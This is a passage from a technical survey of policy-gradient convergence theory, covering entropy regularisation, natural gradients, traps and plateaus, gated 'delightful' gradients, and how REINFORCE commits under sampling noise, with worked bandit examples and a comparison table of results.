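The slow final approach comes from having the best policy at infinity. Entropy regularisation moves the optimum to finite logits by adding a reward for randomness. In a bandit, the objective becomes

E[r(a) − τ log π(a)]

The average of −log π(a) is the policy's entropy, which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus.

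The best policy for this objective chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). In the three-action bandit with τ = 0.1, these probabilities are about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001. The policy's expected reward is 0.973, so the bonus reduces expected reward by 0.027. Cen and Chi give a general upper bound on this reduction, τ log n/(1 − γ) for n actions, which is 0.11 here.

Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent approaches this shifted optimum exponentially fast. Their inequality for the regularised objective is

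|gradient| ≥ √(2τ) × (smallest action probability) × √gap

Squaring both sides shows that the gap is at most a multiple of the squared gradient, which is the condition for exponential convergence. The regularised objective curves downward around its optimum, whereas J flattens out as the parameters go to infinity. The optimum also gives every action a positive probability, so the smallest probability doesn't tend to zero during training.

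An exponential rate can still be slow in practice. The guaranteed rate is proportional to the smallest action probability, which is only 0.0001 at the optimum above. At best, the theorem therefore guarantees that the gap shrinks by a factor of e about every 5,500 updates. Lowering τ reduces the loss in reward but makes this probability even smaller.

Mei and colleagues suggest removing the entropy bonus partway through training. At the regularised optimum, the best action is already the most probable, so ordinary gradient ascent can continue from there with c at least 1/K. They also study lowering τ gradually, but prove only partial results. Practitioners usually say the bonus encourages exploration. These theorems show a separate benefit, because they assume exact gradients, which leave nothing to explore.

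Agarwal and colleagues had earlier analysed a stronger penalty, the log barrier, which adds a multiple of the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions to the objective. Unlike entropy, which is bounded, this penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. At a nearly stationary point, every action with a positive advantage must therefore have a probability of at least 1/(2n). The factor π(a|s) can then no longer make the gradient for a good action negligible, and the number of updates needed grows as 1/ε².

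### Natural policy gradient

Another remedy changes the direction of the update and leaves the objective alone. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move. But when the policy is nearly certain of its action, a large change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. Kakade's natural policy gradient (2001) measures a step by how much it changes the policy. The update is

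θ_new = θ + α F⁻¹ ∇J, where F = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to parameter changes in each direction. When F has no inverse, the method uses the pseudoinverse.

In the two-action bandit with J = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the Fisher information F and the slope of J both equal p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good action. The natural gradient is the slope divided by F, so it is always 1. With a step size of 1, natural gradient ascent goes from x = −5 to x = 5 in ten updates, while ordinary gradient ascent takes about 320.

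The same cancellation happens for every tabular softmax policy. The ordinary slope is d(s)π(a|s)A(s, a), and multiplying by F⁻¹ removes the first two factors:

θ_new(s, a) = θ(s, a) + α A(s, a)

In the three-action bandit with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best action now gets the largest update. With a step size of 0.4, J rises from 0.52 to 0.59, compared with 0.546 for the ordinary gradient.

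Agarwal and colleagues' proof of the method's rate needs no gradient domination. In terms of probabilities, the update is

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(αA(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms expresses the advantage through the old and new policies. Substituting this into the performance difference lemma gives

J* − J = (1/α) Σ_s d*(s) [KL(π*, π) − KL(π*, π_new) + log Z(s)]

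KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first two terms in the bracket give the reduction in the policy's divergence from the best policy. If the policy starts out uniform over n actions, these reductions add up to at most log n in any state. The third term is at most α times the improvement in V(s), and V(s) can improve by at most 1/(1 − γ) in total when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

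The best policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the gaps over T updates add up to at most

log n / (α(1 − γ)) + 1/(1 − γ)²

J never decreases, so the final gap between J and its maximum is no larger than the average gap. If α is at least (1 − γ) log n, J is within ε of its maximum after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2,000 updates, regardless of the number of states or actions.

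The bound also contains no ratio of visits, because the update changes every state's logits in proportion to the advantages there, however rarely the system visits that state. The update can do this only because the theorem assumes that the exact advantages are known in every state. A system that estimates advantages from samples still needs coverage, because it has to visit states to estimate their advantages.

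Larger steps can improve the bound. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, show that the natural gradient method is a gentler form of policy iteration. It averages the Q-values of all policies so far and favours the actions with high averages, instead of switching entirely to the best one. If each new step makes up a fixed fraction β of the sum of all step sizes so far, the error bound is multiplied by 1 − (1 − γ)β at each update. With β = 0.5, the step sizes soon double at every update, and for γ = 0.9 the error bound falls by 5% each time. About 90 updates are then enough to bring the error down to 0.1.

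Natural gradients also work well with entropy regularisation. According to Cen and Chi, each update at the largest step size in their theorem multiplies the bound on the regularised gap by γ. Unlike the rate for ordinary gradients, this factor doesn't depend on the smallest action probability.

### Beyond the tabular case

Most large problems have too many states for a table. A log-linear policy instead describes each state and action by a list of features g(s, a) and makes the action probabilities proportional to exp(θ·g(s, a)). *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves exponential convergence for such policies with entropy regularisation, even when states and actions are continuous.

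The main assumption is that for every policy, the regularised Q-values are exactly a linear combination of the features, plus a term that depends only on the state. Some setting of the parameters then represents the policy that best responds to the current Q-values under regularisation. The gradient equals a Fisher matrix, averaged over states, times the difference between these target parameters and the current ones. If the matrix is invertible, the gradient is zero only when the target and current parameters are equal.

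The matrix could still become nearly singular if θ grew without bound. Chen and colleagues prevent this with conditions on the features. One condition makes the entropy penalty grow without limit as θ does. Trigonometric features satisfy it, but some common piecewise-linear ones don't. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and it doesn't cover neural networks because they learn their own features.

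For natural gradients, Nanda and Chen extend their exponential rate to linear approximations of Q, up to an error that grows as the approximation gets worse. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a version for log-linear policies that estimates Q from samples. They bound the gap between the resulting policy and any chosen policy by a term that shrinks as 1/√T, plus terms for sampling error and for how poorly the features represent Q.

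### The main results compared

| Result | Policy class | Gradient | Coverage condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, projected ascent | Tabular, probabilities as parameters | Exact | Starts cover the best policy's states | 1/ε² updates |
| Bhandari and Russo | Closed under policy improvement | Exact | Starts cover the best policy's states | None in general; depends on the one-step problem |
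| Fazel and colleagues, linear-quadratic control | Linear rules with finite cost | Exact | Starting states vary in every direction | Exponential |
| Agarwal and colleagues, softmax ascent | Tabular softmax | Exact | Every state can be a start | Limit only |
| Mei and colleagues, softmax ascent | Tabular softmax | Exact | Every state can be a start | 1/t, with a lower bound of the same order |
| Mei and colleagues, entropy bonus | Tabular softmax | Exact | Every state can be a start | Exponential, to a shifted optimum |
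| Agarwal and colleagues, natural gradient | Tabular softmax | Exact | None | 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates |
| Nanda and Chen, natural gradient with growing steps | Tabular softmax | Exact | None | Exponential |
| Chen and colleagues, entropy bonus | Log-linear, with Q linear in the features | Exact, infinitely small steps | Features vary enough across actions, averaged over starting states | Exponential, to a shifted optimum |
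| Agarwal and colleagues, natural gradient with estimated Q | Log-linear | Sampled | Starts cover the feature directions that matter to the comparison policy | 1/√T, plus error terms |

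## Where does gradient ascent get stuck even with exact gradients?

Gradient ascent can stall short of the best policy at a bad local optimum or on a plateau. The two look alike during training because J stops rising in both. At a bad local optimum, every small change lowers J, so the ascent never leaves. On a plateau, the gradient is tiny but still leads somewhere better, so the ascent eventually escapes, though this can take anywhere from a few thousand updates to more than any computer could perform. If training can start in every state, softmax tables have plateaus but no bad local optima, whereas policies with fewer parameters can have both.

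### A trap made of two words

Suppose a system writes two words, each either "a" or "b", and chooses them independently. It earns 1 for "aa", 0.5 for "bb" and nothing for a mixed pair. If p and q are the probabilities of "a" for the first and second word, then

J = pq + 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/3 + 1.5(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3)

This is the earlier button-matching task, but one match is now worth less. The saddle moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 1/3), where J is 1/3. J increases when either probability is raised if both are above 1/3, and when either is lowered if both are below 1/3.

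At (0.2, 0.2), J is 0.36 and both slopes are −0.2, so gradient ascent lowers both probabilities and J climbs towards a limit of 0.5. From (0.4, 0.4), J starts lower, at 0.34, but climbs to 1.

The negative slope at (0.2, 0.2) comes from changing one word at a time. Making the first word "a" more often gains 1 when the second word is also "a", which happens 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it turns "bb" into "ab" and loses 0.5. The net effect is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. Changing both words together doesn't help at first either, because along the line p = q, J falls from 0.5 at the "bb" corner to 1/3 at the saddle and returns to 0.5 only at p = q = 2/3. The corner is therefore a true local optimum if the parameters are the probabilities themselves. If they are logits, the corner lies at infinity, and the ascent keeps approaching it without reaching it.

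Gradient ascent can get stuck in the same way when the words share one parameter. With p = q throughout, the slope of J is 3p − 1, which is negative when p is below 1/3.

A full table has a separate logit for each of the four pairs, which makes the task a bandit with four actions. If it starts with the same probabilities, "aa" has 0.04, "bb" has 0.64 and each mixed pair has 0.16. The slope for the logit of "aa" is 0.04 × (1 − J) = 0.04 × 0.64 = 0.026, and it stays positive as long as J is below 1. "bb" gains faster at first, with a slope of 0.090, but J still approaches 1 by the convergence theorem for softmax bandits. The table can raise "aa" without raising "ab" or "ba", which the independent policy can't do.

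Letting the second word depend on the first is also enough. Suppose q is now the probability of writing "a" after an "a", and every probability starts at 0.2 again. At first p falls, because a first "a" usually leads to a worthless "ab". Meanwhile q rises, because "a" is the right continuation. With softmax policies and small steps, p stays above about 0.075 until q passes 0.5, and from then on p rises too.

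The same start fails, however, if the parameters are the probabilities themselves. The probability p reaches exactly zero when q has risen only to about 0.31. The system then never writes a first "a", so q no longer affects J, and the ascent stops at J = 0.5. This is the same dead end as in the earlier two-room example, even though the policy visited every state at the start.

### Traps in the literature

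*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-word task with doubled rewards to study cooperation between learning systems. Two agents each choose "a" or "b" and share a reward of 2, 1 or 0. Although both agents observe everything, gradient ascent leads to the worse match from any start with both probabilities below 1/3, because each agent's gradient measures only what happens if that agent changes alone. A single controller with a table over joint actions would face a bandit problem without this trap.

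In their second example, the agent's position can be left, middle or right, and every step outside the middle earns 1. One action moves the agent a step left and the other a step right, and moving against an end leaves it in place. The agent can't see its position, so its policy is a single probability p of going left. At p = 1/2 the gradient is zero and the average reward is 2/3, but p = 1/4 would earn 10/13, or about 0.77. This stationary point is the minimum of J, so after any slight change in p, gradient ascent would climb away from it. But p = 1/2 is also the uniform policy, a common place to start, and exact gradient ascent would stay there.

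A strong enough entropy bonus removes both kinds of trap by making the objective concave in the probabilities, but it also shifts the optimum. In the two-word task, a temperature of 0.375 is enough to remove the traps, and the one remaining optimum has an expected reward of about 0.83.

Gradient ascent can also get stuck when actions share features. Suppose three actions have features −1, 0 and 1 and rewards 0.5, 0 and 1, and the policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(θ × feature). Raising θ shifts probability from the first action towards the third, but along the way some of it goes to the middle action, which has zero reward. If θ starts below about −1, gradient ascent therefore lowers it further, and J approaches 0.5 instead of 1.

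Adding actions and features can greatly increase the number of local maxima. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, study systems that learn from a log of another policy's choices, such as past recommendations on a website. The usual objective multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Aouali and Sakhi show that with linear softmax policies, the number of local maxima of this objective can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with only one situation and non-random rewards.

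The same problem can arise without importance weights, because the objective has the same form as expected reward in a bandit, a sum of action probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. The proof applies a 2019 theorem by Minmin Chen and colleagues to any objective of that form. The problem depends on the shared features, because if each action has its own logit, the slopes π(a)(r(a) − J) can all be zero at a finite θ only when every action has the same reward.

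Aouali and Sakhi recommend replacing each probability in the objective with its logarithm, multiplied by a weight that depends on the reward. For linear softmax policies this objective is concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck below its maximum. But the policy at that maximum chooses each action in proportion to its average weight times its old probability, rather than maximising expected reward. In the three-action bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a uniform old policy and the reward as the weight would give probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, for an expected reward of 0.91. On recommendation data with 60,000 to a million items, such objectives nevertheless matched and often beat the importance-weighted ones, because the optimiser could reach their maximum.

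States that training never visits cause a different failure. In the problem made of separate bandits, Mei and colleagues show that the bad stationary point is also an attractor, so gradient ascent that starts close enough to it converges to it. The ascent still maximises J under the training starts. Because no run can move between these bandits, the example doesn't show whether connected problems need the same condition on starting states, which Mei and colleagues stated as an open question in 2020.

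### A start that costs 7,000 updates

A full table rules out the traps above if training can start in every state, but it can still hold up the ascent for a long time. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on the three-action bandit with a step size of 2/5 from two similar starts:

| Starting probabilities | Expected reward at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.153 | Close to the best policy after 100 updates |
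| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.149 | More than 7,000 updates to escape |

Both starts put 94% of the probability on the worst action. Its advantage is negative, so gradient ascent quickly lowers its probability in both runs and doesn't get stuck there. The runs differ in which action replaces it. From the second start, the initial slopes are 0.0085 for the best action's logit and 0.0376 for the second-best action's. The second-best action's logit grows faster because that action is five times as probable.

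Within about 100 updates, the second-best action has most of the probability and J is close to 0.9. The best action's probability peaks near 0.03, falls to about 0.004 after roughly 2,000 updates, and recovers over the remaining 5,000 or so. A plot of J alone would show a fast rise, a long flat stretch just below 0.9, and then a late improvement.

Mei and colleagues give the condition for leaving the bad region. For three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, the best action's probability keeps rising once

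π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

Here the right side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, while the ratio starts at about 0.01. This threshold rises as the top two rewards get closer. Near the corner where the second action dominates, halving the difference between the top two rewards makes the wait about four times as long. Lowering the best action's starting logit by 1 makes the wait about seven times as long, so it grows exponentially with the difference between the starting logits.

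Gradient ascent can also plateau when the policy is far from deterministic. In another example from Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the policy splits almost evenly between the two worse actions and gives the best one a probability of 0.002, the gradient has a length of only about 0.0025, although J is almost 1 below its maximum.

A large number of actions causes plateaus too. Suppose one of K actions earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and the policy starts uniform. Aouali and Sakhi show that for step sizes up to 1, each update reduces 1/π by at most 4.5, where π is the probability of the good action. Raising that probability from 1/K to 0.1 therefore takes at least (K − 10)/4.5 updates, or about 222,000 for a million actions. It takes this many even though the exact gradient already shows which action is good.

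### The self-trapping mechanism

The second start was slow because worse actions can strengthen a dominant action that isn't the best. In the exact gradient, each action contributes its probability times its advantage times its score. When the bandit's action probabilities are 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, J is 0.885 and the advantages are +0.115, +0.015 and −0.785. The table shows how much each action contributes to each slope, in thousandths.

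| Contribution of | To logit 1 | To logit 2 | To logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | +1.14 | −1.12 | −0.02 |
| Second action | −0.15 | +0.44 | −0.29 |
| Third action | +0.16 | +15.23 | −15.39 |
| Total | +1.15 | +14.55 | −15.70 |

The third action has a large negative advantage, so its term in the softmax gradient lowers its own logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. Almost all of that increase goes to the second action, which already has most of the probability, so the second logit rises nearly 13 times as fast as the first.

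The same effect shows up in the totals, which equal π(a)A(a) for each action. The second action is better than the average only because the third action lowers the average. This advantage is only 0.015, but multiplying it by the action's probability of 0.97 barely reduces it. The best action has a larger advantage, but its low probability makes its slope only a hundredth of that advantage. The trap weakens as the third action becomes rarer. But the third action's slope is also proportional to its probability, so its probability falls more and more slowly.

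### When the wait becomes exponential

In a bandit, starting from the uniform policy prevents this. Mei and colleagues prove that the best action's probability then rises from the first update onwards. In tasks with many states, even a uniform start is not guaranteed to prevent the problem.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct tasks with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1. Training uses exact gradients, begins with a uniform policy and is equally likely to start in any state. For γ above 0.96, enough states S and a step size α below (1 − γ)²/5, bringing the average shortfall in value down to 0.07 takes at least

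(c₁/α) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ))) updates

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The exponent of S is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. Li and colleagues don't give values for the constants, so the formula doesn't yield a number for any particular task.

The delay builds up along a chain of key states, each with many helper states. The first two key states take at least about S/α updates to learn. Each later key state takes at least about as many updates as the key state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first takes 1,000 updates, then ignoring constants, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. An action that will eventually be best looks bad until earlier states in the chain have learned to make use of it. Its probability shrinks in the meantime, so the longer the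 wait, the lower the probability it has to recover from.

This result is consistent with the 1/t rate for softmax ascent, because the constant in that rate depends on the best action's smallest probability during training, which becomes extremely small in these tasks. Agarwal and colleagues had already conjectured that the rate could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. The natural policy gradient avoids the problem because its updates don't shrink for rare actions. At γ = 0.97, it is guaranteed to reach the same accuracy in fewer than 100,000 updates. However, Li and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard, and the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary tasks resemble them.

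A simpler chain produces a plateau when every run starts at one end. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, one of four actions in each state leads a step forward, the other three lead a step back, and the only reward is at the far end. If the forward action has a probability below 1/4 everywhere, the system drifts backwards and its chance of ever reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of length H with γ = H/(H + 1), and with the action probabilities as parameters, they prove that the gradient is at most

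(1/3)^(H/4)

once H is large enough, while J is at least about H/8 below its maximum. At H = 1,000 the gradient is below 10^(−119), far smaller than the smallest positive number in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning. The computer would round it to zero.

Methods that use curvature to escape saddle points don't help either, because for H = 1,000 the bound also covers the second derivatives. For longer chains, it covers higher-order derivatives too.

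The chain satisfies gradient domination, but the ratio of the best policy's state visits to the current policy's grows at least in proportion to 4^H, so the inequality allows a tiny gradient even when the policy is far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the chain is easy for algorithms that track which states they have explored and seek out new ones. Starting with a policy that sometimes reaches the reward avoids the plateau too. This is one reason a good base model helps in training language models, though training can later lose that coverage. In Li and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, training starts from all states with equal probability, so poor coverage can't explain the delay.

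### Delightful policy gradient

The table of contributions suggests a remedy, which is to shrink the contributions of rare, bad actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse a method of this kind that Osband had introduced earlier that year. It keeps the softmax policy and the objective but multiplies each action's contribution by a gate:

gate(a) = σ(A(a) × (−log π(a)) / η), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

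The quantity −log π(a) is the action's surprisal, which is large for rare actions. Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal "delight". The temperature η sets how sharply the gate responds. The gate is close to 1 for a rare good action, close to 0 for a rare bad action, and about 1/2 for an action that the policy nearly always takes. In the limit as η approaches zero, the gate keeps every action with a positive advantage and drops the rest.

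In the example above, the switch removes the third action's row. The slopes for the first two logits become +0.99 and −0.68 thousandths, so the best action now gains on the dominant one. With η = 1, the third action's gate is about 0.04 and the slopes are +0.65 and +0.19 thousandths, so the best action still gains on the dominant one.

Surprisal is essential to this. A gate that used only the advantage would be about 0.31 for the third action no matter how rare that action became, and the second logit would still rise much faster than the first. With surprisal, the gate for a bad action is at most π(a)^(|A(a)|/η), so it shrinks along with the action's probability.

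Mei and Osband prove an escape bound for the switch version with infinitely small steps. Let j be the dominant action, ε = 1 − π(j) the probability left for all the others, K the number of actions and Δ the difference in reward between the best action and j. The policy must be close enough to the corner, and the best action must have a probability of at least ε/K. Then the best action becomes as probable as j, or the policy leaves the region where the proof works, within a time of

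(4K / (Δε)) × log(π(j)/π(1))

Time here is the number of updates times the step size. The proof shows that the log-ratio of the two probabilities rises at a rate of at least Δε/(4K), and that ε doesn't shrink while the policy stays in the region.

Mei and Osband describe this bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but it also contains the factor 1/ε, so starting ten times closer to the corner makes the bound more than ten times larger. For the probabilities 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, the bound is about 18,300, or 46,000 updates with a step size of 2/5. Ordinary gradient ascent needs only about 8,000 updates from the same start. The theorem is more useful for showing that the trap is gone than for predicting how long escape takes.

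Mei and Osband measured escape times experimentally in a bandit with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0. They started both methods near the corner of the second action and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than 1/Δ with the ordinary gradient, while it grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ with the gated gradient at η = 1.

They also prove that the gated method converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t, both in bandits with distinct rewards and in tabular problems where every state remains reachable. In these proofs they describe the remaining bad region near a corner as having measure zero, which isn't quite right. By their own approximation, the region in the three-action bandit contains the policies with π(1) below 4π(3)², so it is thin but has positive area. When π(3) is 0.02, it includes every π(1) below 0.0016, compared with every π(1) below 0.08 for the ordinary gradient.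 In this region the best action still falls behind for a while, and the escape bound does not apply.

Shared parameters can make the gate harmful. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, the system is equally likely to find itself in either of two states. One action earns 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, the other action always earns nothing, and a single logit sets the probability p of the risky action in both. Expected reward is −45p, so p = 0 is best. The slopes for the logit are:

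Ordinary gradient: −45p(1 − p)

Switch version: 5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p)

The ordinary gradient always lowers p. The switch version raises p whenever it is below 1/11, so p settles at 1/11, with an expected reward of about −4.1. When p is small, most of the gradient that lowers p comes from the risky action's large negative advantage in the second state, and the switch removes that contribution. With η = 1, p settles at about 0.116, which is slightly worse. A tabular policy has separate logits for each state, so dropping a correction in one state can't distort the policy in another.

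Neural networks also share parameters across states, but they can often produce different outputs for different states. Mei and Osband tested this with a small network that received a reward of 1 for each handwritten digit it identified correctly. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it for 10,000 steps with either REINFORCE or the gated version, using the same rewards for both. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, the final error with REINFORCE was higher the longer the bad training had lasted. With the gate, it was about the same however long the bad training had lasted. Advantages conflict here too, because a given digit is right for some images and wrong for others, but unlike the single logit in the counterexample, the network can learn to answer differently for different images.

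## Can sampling noise make REINFORCE settle on the wrong action?

With exact gradients, a tabular softmax policy in a bandit always approaches the best action, though it may take a very long time. REINFORCE uses only the rewards of the actions it samples, so an unlucky series of samples can make a bad action so probable that the policy hardly ever tries anything else. Whether the policy can stay stuck on that action forever depends on how fast the probabilities of the other actions fall.

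### The reward-inaction rule

In 1992 Williams had no convergence analysis to offer and relied mainly on simulations. The paper warned that a REINFORCE algorithm need not converge to a local maximum, and its main example was the reward-inaction rule, an existing method for choosing between two actions. If p is the probability of the first action, the rule is

p_new = p + ρ r (y − p)

where ρ is the step size, r is the reward, and y is 1 if the system chose the first action and 0 if it chose the second. A positive reward moves p towards the chosen action, and a reward of zero leaves p alone, hence the name. Williams showed that this is a REINFORCE algorithm without a baseline, with p itself as the parameter and a learning rate of ρp(1 − p).

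With probability 1, the rule ends up always choosing the same action. Williams pointed out that this can be the inferior action, even though the average update is always towards the better one. Similarly, a random walk between two barriers can hit the left one first even if it steps right more often than left.

Suppose the first action earns 1, the second earns 0.5, and ρ = 0.5. The average change in p is 0.25p(1 − p), which is always positive. But each time the system chooses the second action, p shrinks by a quarter. Starting from p = 0.5, the chance that it chooses the second action forever is

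(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5 × 0.75)(1 − 0.5 × 0.75²) … ≈ 0.09

The product stays above zero because its factors approach 1 quickly enough. Runs that choose the better action a few times first can also settle on the wrong one, which brings the total chance of failure to about 14%. With ρ = 0.05, that chance drops below one in a million, but not to zero.

Williams saw a similar failure in simulations of a Gaussian policy. With nonnegative rewards and no baseline, the policy's standard deviation could shrink to zero before its mean reached any local maximum of expected reward. Williams conjectured that every REINFORCE algorithm has some chance, usually small, of converging to a poor policy that no longer varies its actions, and that the baseline affects this chance. Later theorems disproved the conjecture for softmax policies in bandits.

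### Why softmax REINFORCE keeps trying other actions

Now suppose the same two actions each have their own logit, and the system uses REINFORCE without a baseline. When it chooses the inferior action, that action's logit rises by αrp and the better action's logit falls by the same amount, where p is again the probability of the better action. The updates therefore shrink as p does. The table shows p after consecutive inferior choices, with a step size of 0.5 for both rules.

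| Inferior choices in a row | p under reward-inaction | p under softmax REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^(−13) | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^(−126) | 0.002 |

There is a positive chance of never choosing an action again if and only if its future probabilities have a finite sum. Under softmax REINFORCE, the better action's probability p falls roughly as 2/t after t inferior choices in a row. The sum of 2/t grows without limit, so the system is certain to try the better action again. Under reward-inaction, the probabilities add up to 2, so there is a positive chance that the system never tries it again.

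The reward-inaction rule is a natural gradient step estimated from one sample. For the parameter p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and dividing the REINFORCE update by it gives r(y − p). This division stops the updates from shrinking, which helps with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients the shrinking keeps the policy sampling the neglected action.

### Equal noise, different outcomes

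Chung and colleagues tested whether the minimum-variance baseline b* is the safest by comparing it with b* + 1/2 and b* − 1/2, which give updates with the same variance as each other.

They used sampled natural gradients on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, respectively. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the second-best action. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. Some runs with b* itself also failed to reach the best action.

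The low baseline causes the committal behaviour described earlier because almost every reward exceeds it, so almost every update makes the sampled action more likely. Most rewards fall below a high baseline, so the policy keeps shifting probability from the sampled action to the others.

In this bandit b* can lie below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then raises that action's probability. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, every update raises the best action's probability, whichever action the system samples. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best action with probability 1, despite its higher variance, while b* has a positive probability of failing to reach it. Setting a baseline in that range requires knowing roughly what the top two actions earn, so this baseline is more useful as a counterexample than as a method.

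Another experiment used a bandit with two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. It was run 100 times at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest.

One remedy is to choose actions from a separate distribution that gives every action a minimum probability, and to weight the updates to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues prove that natural gradients then converge to the best action with any bounded baseline, if the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. The drawback is that the system keeps taking actions that are probably poor, judging by past rewards.

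### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that the system samples the same action a at every step, and look at how fast the probability of everything else, 1 − π(a), shrinks. The committal rate κ is the largest exponent for which it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ. (Formally, κ is the supremum of the exponents for which t^κ(1 − π(a)) stays bounded.)

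Their main theorem is that an algorithm that samples from its own policy can converge to the best action with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. This is because, as in the table above, the sum of 1/t^κ is finite when κ is greater than 1, so the algorithm might sample the same worse action forever. Softmax REINFORCE has a rate of exactly 1 when rewards are positive. Sampled natural gradients without a baseline have an infinite rate.

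With exact natural gradients, the best action's logit grows fastest, and the policy approaches that action exponentially fast. The sampled version sets the reward of every unsampled action to zero and divides the observed reward by the sampled action's probability, so it adds αr(a)/π(a) to one logit and nothing to the others. This update is correct on average, but sampling a bad action t times in a row raises its logit by at least tαr(a), and the other actions' probabilities fall exponentially in t. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that the policy has some chance of settling permanently on any action, even the worst.

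A low committal rate doesn't guarantee reaching the best action, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero. But fast convergence requires a high rate on the best action, and an algorithm with no advance information about which action is best will usually commit just as fast to a worse one. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that if an algorithm has equal rates on the best action and some worse action, and one further condition holds, it can't both be certain to reach the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. The theorem assumes noiseless rewards, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing which action to sample.

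One way around the trade-off is to do several fast runs and keep the best. If each run fails 14% of the time, as in the reward-inaction example, three independent runs all fail only 0.3% of the time. Mei, Dai and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off explains why algorithms such as PPO, which they regard as based on natural gradients, give such different results with different random seeds. This is plausible, but their theorems don't cover clipped updates or neural networks, either of which could also make results depend on the seed.

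### How a value baseline repairs the natural gradient

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that an ordinary baseline, the expected reward J, makes sampled natural gradients reliable. With this baseline, sampling action a changes its logit by α(r(a) − J)/π(a).

In the bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, suppose the action probabilities are 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, so that J = 0.885. Sampling the second action raises its logit by 0.93α without a baseline, but by only 0.015α with the baseline. If the third action's probability then falls to 0.001 and the second action's rises by the same amount, J rises just above 0.9, and sampling the second action lowers its logit. In general, J approaches the reward of whichever action dominates, so the updates towards that action shrink and the committal rate is 1.

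Lower variance can't be the explanation, because even with the baseline, the variance contains the term (r(a) − J)²/π(a) for each action, which can grow without limit as a worse action becomes rare. Sampling the rare action then causes a huge update, but this does no harm when the rewards are noise-free. Each update makes the sampled action more likely if it earns more than average and less likely if it earns less, so J never falls.

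The paper proves convergence to the best action with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t. But the proof requires the baseline to be the true J, and for noisy rewards it also requires a step size calculated from the true mean rewards, which a learning system doesn't know. Convergence can also be slow. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. The policy took about 8 million updates to move away from the worse action.

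### Convergence with a constant step size

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that softmax REINFORCE converges in a bandit without the shrinking steps that the general convergence theorems need. When one action has a probability of 0.99, sampling it barely changes the policy, and the policy rarely samples the others. The average squared length of an update is therefore at most a constant times the length of the true gradient, so the noise shrinks as the gradient does.

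They prove convergence to the best action with probability 1 for the step size

α = Δ² / (40 K^(3/2) R³)

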